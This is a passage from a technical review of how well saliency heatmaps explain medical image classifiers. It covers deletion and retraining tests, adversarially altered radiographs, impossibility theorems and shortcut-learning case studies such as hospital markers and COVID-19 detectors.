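Researchers measure $h$, but the other three numbers are unknown. In Chapagai and colleagues' test, DenseNet-121 had a hit rate of 54% at Stanford. This could mean that every prediction relied on the disease but Grad-CAM peaked on it only 54% of the time, or that only 54% of the predictions relied on the disease and Grad-CAM always showed correctly what the model used. The hospital needs a better heatmap method in the first case and a better classifier in the second.

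High hit rates are ambiguous too. Enlarged hearts hardly vary in position, so $b$ may be close to 1 for them, which would make the same network's 96% hit rate weak evidence that it used the heart.

### Sound evidence outside the box

The table treats everything except the lesion as faulty evidence, but radiologists also use signs elsewhere in the image. For example, a large pneumothorax can push the windpipe towards the other side of the chest. If a classifier used this real sign of the disease, a faithful heatmap would highlight the windpipe. That heatmap would count as a miss if it were scored against a box around the air beside the collapsed lung.

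Sometimes the evidence for a finding is that something is missing from the image. Saporta and colleagues point out that radiologists detect a pneumothorax partly by the lack of normal lung markings near the chest wall. This sign depends on a contrast between two areas, so the heatmap has no single correct place to peak.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier recognised the car partly by the road, a correct heatmap highlights the road and therefore scores lower when compared with a box around the car. Highlighting the road, the windpipe or a hospital's marker lowers a localisation score in the same way, although only the windpipe would be acceptable evidence in a diagnosis.

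### Removing pixels and recording the score

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that need no boxes. The deletion test works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by their heatmap values.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a fill, such as a uniform grey, and record the probability that the model now gives the class.
3. Repeat with the next pixels until none of the original image remains.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

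If the map ranks the pixels correctly, the probability falls early and the area is small. The insertion test instead starts with a heavily blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good map gives a large area.

The four-cell network, whose CAM is (6, −2, 0, 2), illustrates the calculation for deletion. We assume that a removed cell contributes nothing and that a sigmoid turns the class score into a probability.

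| Order of removal | Start | 1 cell removed | 2 cells | 3 cells | 4 cells | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest CAM value first | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Lowest CAM value first | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

Removing the top left cell takes away most of the evidence at once. Removing the cells in the reverse order first raises the probability, because the top right cell counted against pneumonia.

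Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, remove whole regions instead of pixels. Their test, iterative removal of features, divides the image into segments of similar pixels and ranks the segments by their average heat. It then replaces them one by one with the mean colour of the dataset. If $p_0$ is the original probability and $p_l$ the probability after $l$ of the $L$ segments have gone, the score is roughly

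$$\text{IROF} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(1 - \frac{p_l}{p_0}\Big)$$

and higher is better. This test can disagree with deletion even when both work as intended. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) explains that one map may pick out the few pixels that do most damage when removed, while another identifies the important regions. The former would do well on deletion and the latter on region removal.

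### What fills the gap

A radiograph with grey holes resembles nothing in the training data. If the probability falls, the holes may have removed evidence the model used, or the model may be responding unpredictably to a strange image. The fill can even add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier might mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon. They used blurring for insertion because it avoids such sharp edges, but not for deletion, because a good classifier can often identify what a small blurred patch contained.

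The choice of fill can reverse a ranking even in a two-pixel model. Let the score be $x_1 + 2x_2$, with $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.5$.

| Fill | Drop in score when pixel 1 is replaced | Drop when pixel 2 is replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Grey (0.4) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With black, pixel 2 matters slightly more than pixel 1, but with grey, pixel 1 matters more than twice as much as pixel 2. Both answers are correct because each describes a different change to the image.

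Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved that the choice of fill can change which heatmap method scores best. For a linear model and a fill of zero, integrated gradients and occlusion are among the methods with the best possible deletion score. If the test adds uniform random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad score best. A researcher could therefore choose a fill that favours a preferred method.

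They found the same instability in a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, where the ranking of more than 15 methods on the deletion test changed with the fill. Insertion rankings were more stable, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside what the network had been trained on, so maps scored well mostly by quickly making the image look normal again. None of the existing fills they tried both removed the information and kept the image close to the training data. Many images made entirely of fill still led the network to predict some class confidently. Their own fill, optimised to leave the network's second-to-last layer inactive, gave a better compromise.

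The choice of fill can change the deletion score a lot. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested attention rollout on a small vision transformer that classified defects on silicon wafers. With the same model and method, the deletion score was 0.221 with a fill of zero and 0.693 with blur. Zero is a natural fill for wafer maps, where it stands for the background. Medical images have no equally obvious choice, because a black patch inside a lung could look like trapped air.

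The order of removal also matters. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) measured the reliability of region removal on satellite images. Reliability was 0.75 when the researchers replaced segments with the mean value, starting with the least important, and 0.64 when they started with the most important. It fell to 0.58 when they used random values instead of the mean.

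A related test keeps only the part of the image that the heatmap marks. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, Grad-CAM scored 0.594 on chest radiographs, lower than a random mask, which scored 0.683. The researchers thought Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused than those of better-scoring methods, and advised caution about the metric. But looking focused isn't evidence that a map is faithful to the model, so the disagreement alone doesn't discredit the test. A better reason for caution is that a random mask may keep scattered pixels from the whole chest, which preserve its overall layout, whereas Grad-CAM keeps one patch.

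### Retraining on the altered images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that when pixels are removed, much of the fall in a model's accuracy can come from the images being unlike those it was trained on. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the mean colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs classified only 0.5% of these images correctly. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% on intact photographs, so most of the information had survived.

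Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore removes the pixels that a heatmap method ranks highest from both the training and test images, then trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. If the method is good, accuracy should drop more than it does when random pixels are removed. On three collections of photographs, input gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages several noisy maps, did worse than a single map. Two variants, one that squares the maps before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

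The team also tried the test on synthetic data with 16 features, only four of which they had made informative about the label. They fitted a linear model and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly when they didn't retrain the model, which made this ranking look good. When they did retrain it, accuracy held until all 12 were gone, which correctly showed that the ranking was the worst.

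In this example, the fall without retraining was partly genuine, because the model did depend on the 12 uninformative features. All 16 features contained a shared disturbance, and the linear model could use those 12 to estimate it and subtract it from the other four. A pneumonia classifier might similarly use healthy lung to judge how brightly the film was exposed. Deletion without retraining can detect that kind of reliance, whereas retraining measures which pixels are needed to predict the label.

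ROAR's main limitation for explaining a medical classifier is that it tests a new network, not the one that made the prediction. If a drain and a collapsed lung both reveal a pneumothorax, the new network can rely on the drain when the lung is removed from the images, and accuracy may hardly change. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that evidence can be redundant and recommend removing different amounts of the image to look for a sudden drop in accuracy.

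*Local Additive Feature Attribution* still considers ROAR one of the more defensible tests because it controls for unfamiliar images, but notes the drawback that every measurement requires retraining. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking methods by ROAR scores alone, because the scores depend partly on the structure of the data and on how much a map varies from pixel to pixel, regardless of how good the explanation is.

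Researchers can also test heatmaps on a network that they know cannot use part of the image, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues did with a strip of the image. This test needs neither replacement pixels nor retraining, but it only detects heatmaps that highlight an area the network doesn't use.

### Better localisation without clearly better faithfulness

If localisation and faithfulness are different properties, improving one doesn't necessarily improve the other. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested this on brain MRI in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. Their dataset has 3,064 slices from 233 patients, who each had one of three types of tumour. Radiologists had outlined every tumour.

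They trained one ResNet-50 in the ordinary way and another with an added penalty for inconsistent heatmaps. Flipping a scan from left to right should also flip its Grad-CAM map. The penalty was small when the map of a flipped or cropped scan matched the original scan's map, flipped or cropped the same way, and differed from the maps of other scans. Training used no tumour outlines. The table gives averages over five splits of the patients into training and test sets.

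| Measure | Ordinary training | Training for consistent maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Hit rate | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of heat inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation scores improved for all three types of tumour. Of the faithfulness scores, insertion improved, deletion got worse and region removal stayed the same.

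These results don't show that faithfulness fell. The changes in insertion and deletion were no larger than the typical spread between the five test sets, and the team used only one random seed. The comparison is also between two different networks, which may respond differently to damaged images even when their maps are equally good. Akter and colleagues conclude only that the gain in localisation can't be taken as a gain in faithfulness.

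Both networks classified pituitary tumours with more than 94% accuracy, but the hit rate was 7.1% with ordinary training and 12.7% with the penalty. Only 3% to 5% of the heat lay inside the tumour. Yet with ordinary training, these maps had the best deletion score (0.07) and the best region-removal score (0.91) of the three tumour types. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the network relied on the highlighted tissue outside the tumour.

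The insertion score suggests the opposite, since at 0.43 it was the worst of the three. Meningiomas had the best insertion score (0.96) and the worst deletion score (0.69). This could happen if the network tended to call any badly damaged scan a meningioma. The probability of a pituitary tumour would then fall quickly no matter which pixels were removed. Removing pixels in a random order as a control would help distinguish these explanations.

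A separate study gives reason to suspect that the network didn't need the tumour. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, reached high accuracy on the same dataset without any information about the tumour. They attribute this to how radiologists chose which slice of each brain to include. This shows that a classifier could rely on other evidence, but not that Akter and colleagues' networks did, and Akter and colleagues don't claim that they did.

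### Images designed to separate the map from the prediction

A faithful map should change when the reasons for a prediction change. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, searched for chest radiographs on which this fails. They used techniques from adversarial attacks, which make tiny, calculated pixel changes to mislead a network.

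The team tested seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM and XRAI, on two networks trained to detect five findings. In the sensitivity test, an algorithm altered each radiograph to reverse the prediction while leaving the heatmap unchanged. In the robustness test, it kept the prediction and pulled the heat towards a square in the top right corner. The table again gives map similarity as the structural similarity index.

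| Test | AUC, original images | AUC, altered images | Similarity to the original map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the prediction, keep the map | 0.88 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.76 to 0.88 |
| Keep the prediction, change the map | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.32 to 0.54 |

An AUC of 0.01 means that the attack almost completely reversed the ranking of patients. In one example, the predicted probability of atelectasis fell from 67.1% to 2% while the heatmaps stayed much the same.

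Zhang and colleagues summarise each test with a number they call prediction-saliency correlation. For each image $i$, they measure how far the prediction $p_i$ and the map $m_i$ move when the image changes, and correlate the two distances over all images:

$$\text{PSC} = \operatorname{corr}\big(D(p_i, p'_i),\; D(m_i, m'_i)\big)$$

$D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions, and the dashes mark values for the altered image. A correlation of 1 would mean that maps and predictions change together. The highest values were 0.26 for sensitivity and 0.13 for robustness, but low values are unsurprising because the algorithm deliberately kept either the map or the prediction constant. The correlation is therefore more useful for comparing methods under the same attack than for estimating how a map behaves on ordinary scans.

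An unchanged map can still be correct. If the evidence weakens equally everywhere, a normalised overlay stays the same and marks the right place, but a doctor couldn't tell from it that the evidence had almost vanished.

One objection is that such images don't turn up in a clinic. Someone had to build them, using detailed knowledge of a network, to change the prediction while preserving the heatmap, and ordinary differences between patients or scanners aren't designed to do that. The objection is right about frequency. Zhang and colleagues' results don't estimate how often a heatmap fails to match a prediction in normal use, and the team left simulating realistic variation to later work.

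The test does show that these methods don't guarantee a link between the map and the prediction. A familiar-looking heatmap therefore isn't proof that a prediction is sound, even if the two usually agree. The attack also worked, though less well, on a commercial vendor's research prototype whose internals Zhang and colleagues couldn't see. They altered radiographs to mislead three of their own networks, then gave the altered images to the prototype. Its average AUC over four findings fell by 8.6%, while the similarity of its heatmaps stayed above 0.88.

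Looking at the radiographs would not have reliably revealed the alterations. After practising on 150 labelled pairs, two doctors studied 270 pairs of one original and one altered image. A radiologist with 15 years of experience picked the altered image in 121 pairs, slightly fewer than the 135 expected from guessing. The other doctor, with two years of experience, picked it in 63. That is too far below 135 to be chance, so this doctor may have noticed a difference but mistaken the altered image for the original.

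### What the mathematics rules out

The tests so far examine particular methods. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit for a family of methods that includes integrated gradients and SHAP. These methods compare the image with a baseline, such as a black image. They are complete, which means that the values on the map add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. They are also linear, which means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's value depends only on its own function.

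These properties cause trouble even with one feature, although they sound desirable. If the baseline is 0 and the actual value is 1, completeness forces the attribution to equal $f(1) - f(0)$.

| Model | Attribution | Slope at the actual value |
|---|---|---|
| $f(x) = x$ | 1 | 1 |
| $f(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ | 1 | −1 |
| $f(x) = x - x^2$ | 0 | −1 |

The top two models get the same attribution, although a small increase in the feature raises one score and lowers the other. The bottom model gets an attribution of zero but is just as sensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues give the brightness of a watermark on a radiograph as an example of something a model should ignore. If that were the feature here, a zero on the map would wrongly suggest that the watermark had no effect.

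The theorem extends this to any number of features and to any model class rich enough to contain certain simple piecewise linear functions, as most neural networks are. Suppose a user tries to decide from the map whether the model behaves in one way or another near the actual image. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of detecting the behaviour in any model that has it, and specificity is the lowest probability of correctly ruling it out. Then

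$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which is what a user could achieve by guessing without looking at the map.

This is a worst-case result. Networks trained on real data might avoid the troublesome functions, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of three collections of small images and found the right answers by changing individual pixels and recording the output. All the methods they tried on images performed close to random guessing, including plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which the theorem doesn't cover. Because these experiments tested the effects of single pixels, they don't show that heatmaps are equally uninformative about whether a whole region, such as a lesion several centimetres wide, influenced a diagnosis.

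The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM isn't complete in general. It also doesn't contradict HiResCAM's guarantee, which applies only to the last step of a network. That step is linear, and attributions recover the behaviour of linear models.

Correlated features cause a separate difficulty. One network might rely mainly on the drain and another, equally accurate, mainly on the edge of the lung. A faithful ranking would put a different feature first for each network, while a stable ranking would have to be the same for both. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of closely correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that it ranks every pair.

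Neighbouring pixels in a scan are strongly correlated, which suggests attributing importance to regions rather than to single pixels. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports this in theory. It proves that ordinary attributions, with one value per feature, can fail on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups of features can succeed.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and then testing it directly. To find out whether a pixel affects the score, a user can try several random values for it. Let $\delta$ be the largest change tried, $\varepsilon$ the smallest effect worth detecting and $L$ a limit on how steeply the score can change. With $n$ trials, the probability of detecting a real effect is at least

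$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

and there are no false alarms. For $L = 1$, changes of up to 5% and an effect of 1%, five trials give 92%. A watermark of ten pixels already takes about 20,000 trials, because the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A lesion can cover thousands of pixels, so testing it means changing the whole region at once, and the answer again depends on what replaces it.

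## Can heatmaps expose a model that relies on the wrong evidence?

Heatmaps can give a first hint that a model relies on the wrong evidence, especially when that evidence is a visible object in one place. They often fail when the evidence has no clear location or when nobody knows what to look for. They also sometimes highlight an object that the model ignores. In the best-known cases from chest radiographs, the proof came from other tests.

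### Body fat as evidence of atherosclerosis

To diagnose atherosclerosis on a chest CT scan, radiologists look for signs such as calcium deposits in the large vessels. Draelos and Carin (2021), in *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes*, trained a network to detect atherosclerosis and 79 other abnormalities, using a collection of 36,316 scans with whole-scan labels. For one overweight patient, the HiResCAM map for atherosclerosis highlighted fat in the body wall instead of the vessels. Body fat predicts the label because overweight people have a higher risk of the disease, but many of them don't have it.

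The predicted probability for this patient was 170% above the network's average. For a thinner patient with obvious deposits, it was only 108% above average, which fits the suspicion that the network gave too much weight to fat.

Draelos and Carin then retrained the network with a penalty for using the wrong organ. Software took the location of each abnormality from the radiology reports and combined it with automatic outlines of the lungs and the middle of the chest. This gave every abnormality an allowed region without any manual drawing. If $a_i$ is the heatmap's value in cell $i$, the new loss is

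$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i\ \text{forbidden}} \log(1 - a_i)$$

The penalty for a forbidden cell is zero when the heatmap's value there is 0 and grows without limit as the value approaches 1. With the penalty, the share of attention in the allowed organs rose from 20.7% to 27.6%, so almost three quarters of it was still outside them. When measured with Grad-CAM, the share rose only from 20.1% to 21.4%, so an auditor using that method would hardly have noticed a change.

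The higher share is weak evidence that the network now uses better evidence, because training optimised the same map that the team then measured. The thinner patient's result is more convincing, because the probability rose to 157% above average, as it should if the network relied less on fat. But this is one patient, and the team did not edit the fat in a scan to see whether the prediction changed.

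### Hospital markers and image edges

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest radiographs from three US hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the radiographs were labelled positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the radiographs from these two by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

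Zech and colleagues made the study's heatmaps for a network they had trained to recognise the hospital, separate from the pneumonia model. The heatmaps highlighted the corners of the image and the metal tokens that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side. They show that a radiograph contains plenty of information about where it comes from, but not that the pneumonia model used it. Draelos and Carin nevertheless describe them as evidence of what the pneumonia model used.

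Zech and colleagues got that evidence from a different experiment, in which they put together groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. In every group, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the team varied how those cases were split between the two systems. They tested each model on new images from the same two systems and on images from Indiana.

| Pneumonia in the training data | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
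|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% at Mount Sinai, 9.9% at NIH | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the model did on images from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it did on images from other hospitals. We would expect this from a model that relies partly on recognising the hospital, and the experiment needed no heatmaps to show it.

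Heatmaps were more useful in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020). Many early COVID-19 detectors were trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a detector with 408 positive radiographs from publications and websites and negative ones from ChestX-ray14. On images from Spain, it lost half of its predictive performance. Simpler networks did no better, and the drop remained when the team counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

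The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted side markers, arrows and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the model relied on these features outside the lungs. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative radiograph. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

| Change to the radiograph | Effect on the predicted odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
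|---|---|---|
| Positive image gets the negative image's marker | Fell by a factor of about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image gets the positive image's marker | Rose about a million-fold | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners of a negative image | Rose about 700-fold | 4 of 1,000 |

The heatmaps were useful for this audit because they identified specific suspect features, and the swaps showed that these features affected the prediction. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanation methods should be a prerequisite for clinical use. But their case was unusually favourable because the sources differed completely and a person could recognise the markers at a glance.

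### When nobody knows what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't already suspect it. They used hand radiographs sorted into five age groups, knee radiographs graded for arthritis, and photographs of dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

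They then added the artefact to images that a model had assigned to other classes, to check that the model had learned the shortcut. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the planted class. For a normal model, the share that switched had to stay below 10% for every artefact.

The table gives the structural similarity index of heatmaps for the hand radiographs and the hospital tag. An ideal heatmap of a faulty model would highlight only the tag.

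| Heatmaps compared | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal: faulty model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern: faulty and normal models, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm: faulty and normal models, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
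| False alarm: normal model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The known-signal scores suggest that heatmaps can confirm a suspicion that a model relies on a visible tag. The user needs images that contain the tag and has to compute the map for the class the tag predicts.

The cause-for-concern scores apply when none of a user's images contain the tag. A high similarity means that the faulty model's maps look like a normal model's, as they mostly did with guided backpropagation. The other three methods produced maps that differed more, but a user still might not find the fault. Arun and colleagues got similarities below 0.3 from SmoothGrad when they trained the same network twice. A user also has no normal model for comparison.

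The false alarms are at least as serious, because an auditor relying on these maps could reject a sound model. The normal model ignored the tag, but its maps were almost as similar to a map of the tag as the faulty model's were. For the dog photographs, the input gradient's similarity score was even higher with the normal model (0.76) than with the faulty one (0.71).

None of the methods reliably showed that the faulty models depended on the blurred background. The blur occupied only part of each image, so the problem isn't limited to shortcuts that cover the whole image.

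Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants learned about possible shortcuts beforehand. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
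|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The heatmaps made people somewhat less willing to recommend the faulty model, but the median rating only fell to the middle of the scale. The only people who clearly rejected the model had been given a warning and shown concept scores. These scores measure how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses, such as a hospital tag, so they don't help a user who hasn't thought of the tag. The participants judged dog photographs, and radiologists might notice more on a radiograph.

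### Information that a person can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) disagree with part of this conclusion in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They criticise the similarity scores and show that, in a toy example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, where a perfect method scored 1. This weakens the evidence from those scores but doesn't affect the ratings by the 200 participants.

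Their own test replaces the human user with a second classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. The second classifier learned from the heatmaps of 70 models of each kind, then sorted the heatmaps of the other 60 models into the same two groups. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The images showed simple two- or three-dimensional shapes, and the heatmaps came from integrated gradients.

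| Artefact | 2D shapes, all images | 2D shapes, unaffected images | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, unaffected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise over the whole image | 72% | 61% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

"Unaffected images" had no artefact and belonged to classes that the artefact didn't predict. Their heatmaps showed no obvious sign of the shortcut, yet for the 3D shapes, the second classifier identified nearly all the faulty models.

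The maps therefore contain information about shortcuts, even when the shortcut is noise with no location. But the second classifier was trained on thousands of maps from models known to have, or not to have, that particular shortcut. A hospital auditing a model usually has only that model and no such collection of maps. To build the collection, it would have to know the shortcut already, and it could then test for it directly. Cardozo and colleagues see their result as a reason to develop tools that extract the hidden information. They didn't test whether a classifier trained on one artefact could detect another, which would be closer to finding an unknown shortcut.

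### Better maps and better models

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found evidence against their starting assumption that a model with its heatmap in the right place will also work at a new hospital.

They first made images with one or two crosses, where the number of crosses defined the class. A small box in a bottom corner also predicted the class in the training images, but it indicated the opposite class in the test images. An ordinary network learned to rely on the box and got an AUC of 0 on the test images, which means it ranked every pair of images from opposite classes in the wrong order.

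The team then used outlines of the crosses to discourage networks from using anything else. Some methods penalised gradients outside the outline. Another penalised differences between the network's internal values for the original image and for a copy with shuffled background pixels. In this simple setting, networks whose heatmaps overlapped more with the crosses generally did better on the test images.

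One exception was a network trained only on images with shuffled backgrounds. It could not have learned to rely on the box, and it generalised well, but its heatmap on normal images still highlighted the box. Someone judging by the heatmap alone would have wrongly rejected the network.

Viviano and colleagues then built two tasks from public medical images in which the disease was correlated with the imaging site or view, and made that correlation different in the training and test images. The methods again improved performance on the test images, but better maps were not strongly linked to better performance. The team suggests that the cause of poor generalisation may not always lie in a particular part of the image. Unreliable heatmaps could also hide a real link, and the result doesn't show which explanation is right. In either case, developers still need to test the model on new data,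 even if its maps improve.

### Plausible maps for wrong predictions

Chapagai and colleagues tested in 2026 whether heatmaps can at least reveal individual errors at a new hospital. They measured how strongly a map concentrates on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heat inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the chest region covers}}$$

An evenly spread map scores 1. If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heat, the score is 1.5.

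Around half to two thirds of the networks' positive calls were wrong, depending on the hospital and network. The team compared how well $E$ and the network's confidence separated correct calls from wrong ones. Confidence here means how far the network's score was above the threshold for a positive call. The table gives the AUC for DenseNet-121, where 0.5 means guessing.

| Hospital | Heat on the chest | Confidence |
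|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Confidence was a better guide than map concentration to which positive calls were wrong at every site, although only a modest one. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the positive calls were wrong. Keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50.3%.

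Combining the two measures didn't help. At the training hospital, among calls with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong. In Hanoi, they were less likely to be wrong. An error detector that the team had calibrated at the training hospital therefore performed worse in Hanoi when it included the maps. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to the mix of findings at each site, which a hospital can't know in advance.

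Wrong predictions usually had plausible heatmaps. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's positive predictions had heatmaps with less heat on the chest than a uniform heatmap would have. A confident false positive requires strong evidence somewhere in the image, and that evidence is often in the chest too.

This is a coarse measure of plausibility. A chest drain is inside the chest region, so a map that highlights it can score as well as one that highlights the collapsed lung. Some predictions counted as wrong at the training hospital may also have been correct, because its labels came from text mining. The results show that this check is not a useful error detector, but a finer comparison with the anatomy could do better.

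### Accurate models with heat outside the brain

In *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps*, Jelitzki, Reichenbach and Windberger (2026) used a similar check to choose between models. They trained seven networks to distinguish 101 people with schizophrenia from 91 healthy people using brain MRI. All seven had an average accuracy above 70%, with no significant differences between them.

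Their Grad-CAM maps were very different. The team rejected any network with more than half of its heat outside the brain, which ruled out four of the seven. They dropped a fifth network because its maps had roughly the same centre for patients and healthy people. The maps from the two remaining networks both emphasised the frontal part of the brain, but the 1% of locations that best separated patients from healthy people in one network did not overlap with the top 1% in the other.

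Jelitzki and colleagues suggest that networks with implausible maps may have memorised the dataset, which is a real risk with only 192 people. The maps alone can't confirm this, because Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong places and enlarging a coarse map spreads the highlighting across the edge of the brain.

The 50% limit also doesn't account for the size of the brain in the image. If the brain filled 40% of the scan, a perfectly even map would have 60% of its heat outside it and fail. Dividing by the area, as Chapagai and colleagues did, would correct for this. A more direct test would be to black out the brain and see whether the networks could still tell the two groups apart.

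### What blur does to an audit

A heatmap can fail to reveal a shortcut that lies next to the disease. If the tip of a drain and the edge of a collapsed lung lie in the same cell of a coarse grid, the map can't separate them, so the overlay looks equally good whether the network uses the lung or the drain.

A shortcut in the contrast or texture of the whole image gives a heatmap no specific region to highlight. Suppose a hospital's image processing adds 3 to every cell of the four-cell network, while a lesion adds 2 to the top left cell. The last column shows the map after normalisation.

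| Radiograph | Class map | Class score | Probability | Map on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion, neutral contrast | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 62% | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Lesion, hospital's contrast | (5, 3, 3, 3) | 3.5 | 97% | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| No lesion, hospital's contrast and a trace of noise | (3, 3.1, 3, 3) | 3.0 | 95% | (0, 1, 0, 0) |

For the patient with the lesion at this hospital, six sevenths of the score comes from the contrast, but the displayed heatmap shows only the lesion. The healthy patient gets almost the same probability, and a trace of noise appears as a bright spot on their heatmap.

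Something similar happened in Zech and colleagues' maps of what identified the hospital. On average, the network could identify an NIH radiograph with at least 95% certainty from any one of 36 of the 49 cells. The team subtracted the average from each map to make the strongest features stand out, so the published examples mainly highlight the metal token. The network could probably have recognised the hospital even without the token.

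Shortcuts of this kind also occur in practice. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites earlier work by the same team on Alzheimer's classifiers that used signs of a patient's sex or race in brain MRI that a person couldn't see. The team found this by checking how closely the disease heatmaps matched heatmaps for sex and race. With this method, the shortcut doesn't have to be a visible object, but someone has to suspect the attribute and have labels for it. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) reports that shortcuts spread across the image emerge in a network's earlier layers and localised ones in later layers. Grad-CAM usually takes its map from the last layers.

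A few convincing heatmaps don't show that the rest are free of shortcuts. If a shortcut is visible in 10% of a model's heatmaps, there is a 59% chance that none of five randomly chosen heatmaps will show it. A reviewer would need 29 random heatmaps for a 95% chance of seeing the shortcut, and would still have to recognise it. These figures don't apply if the developer picks the examples.

*RoentMod* (2025) points out that reviewing hundreds of maps by hand is slow. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes an alternative called SpRAy, which groups large numbers of heatmaps by similarity so that an expert can look at each group and ask what strategy it represents. A group of maps with a bright corner would stand out even if it were small, but a contrast shortcut might not form a group.

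### Stronger checks

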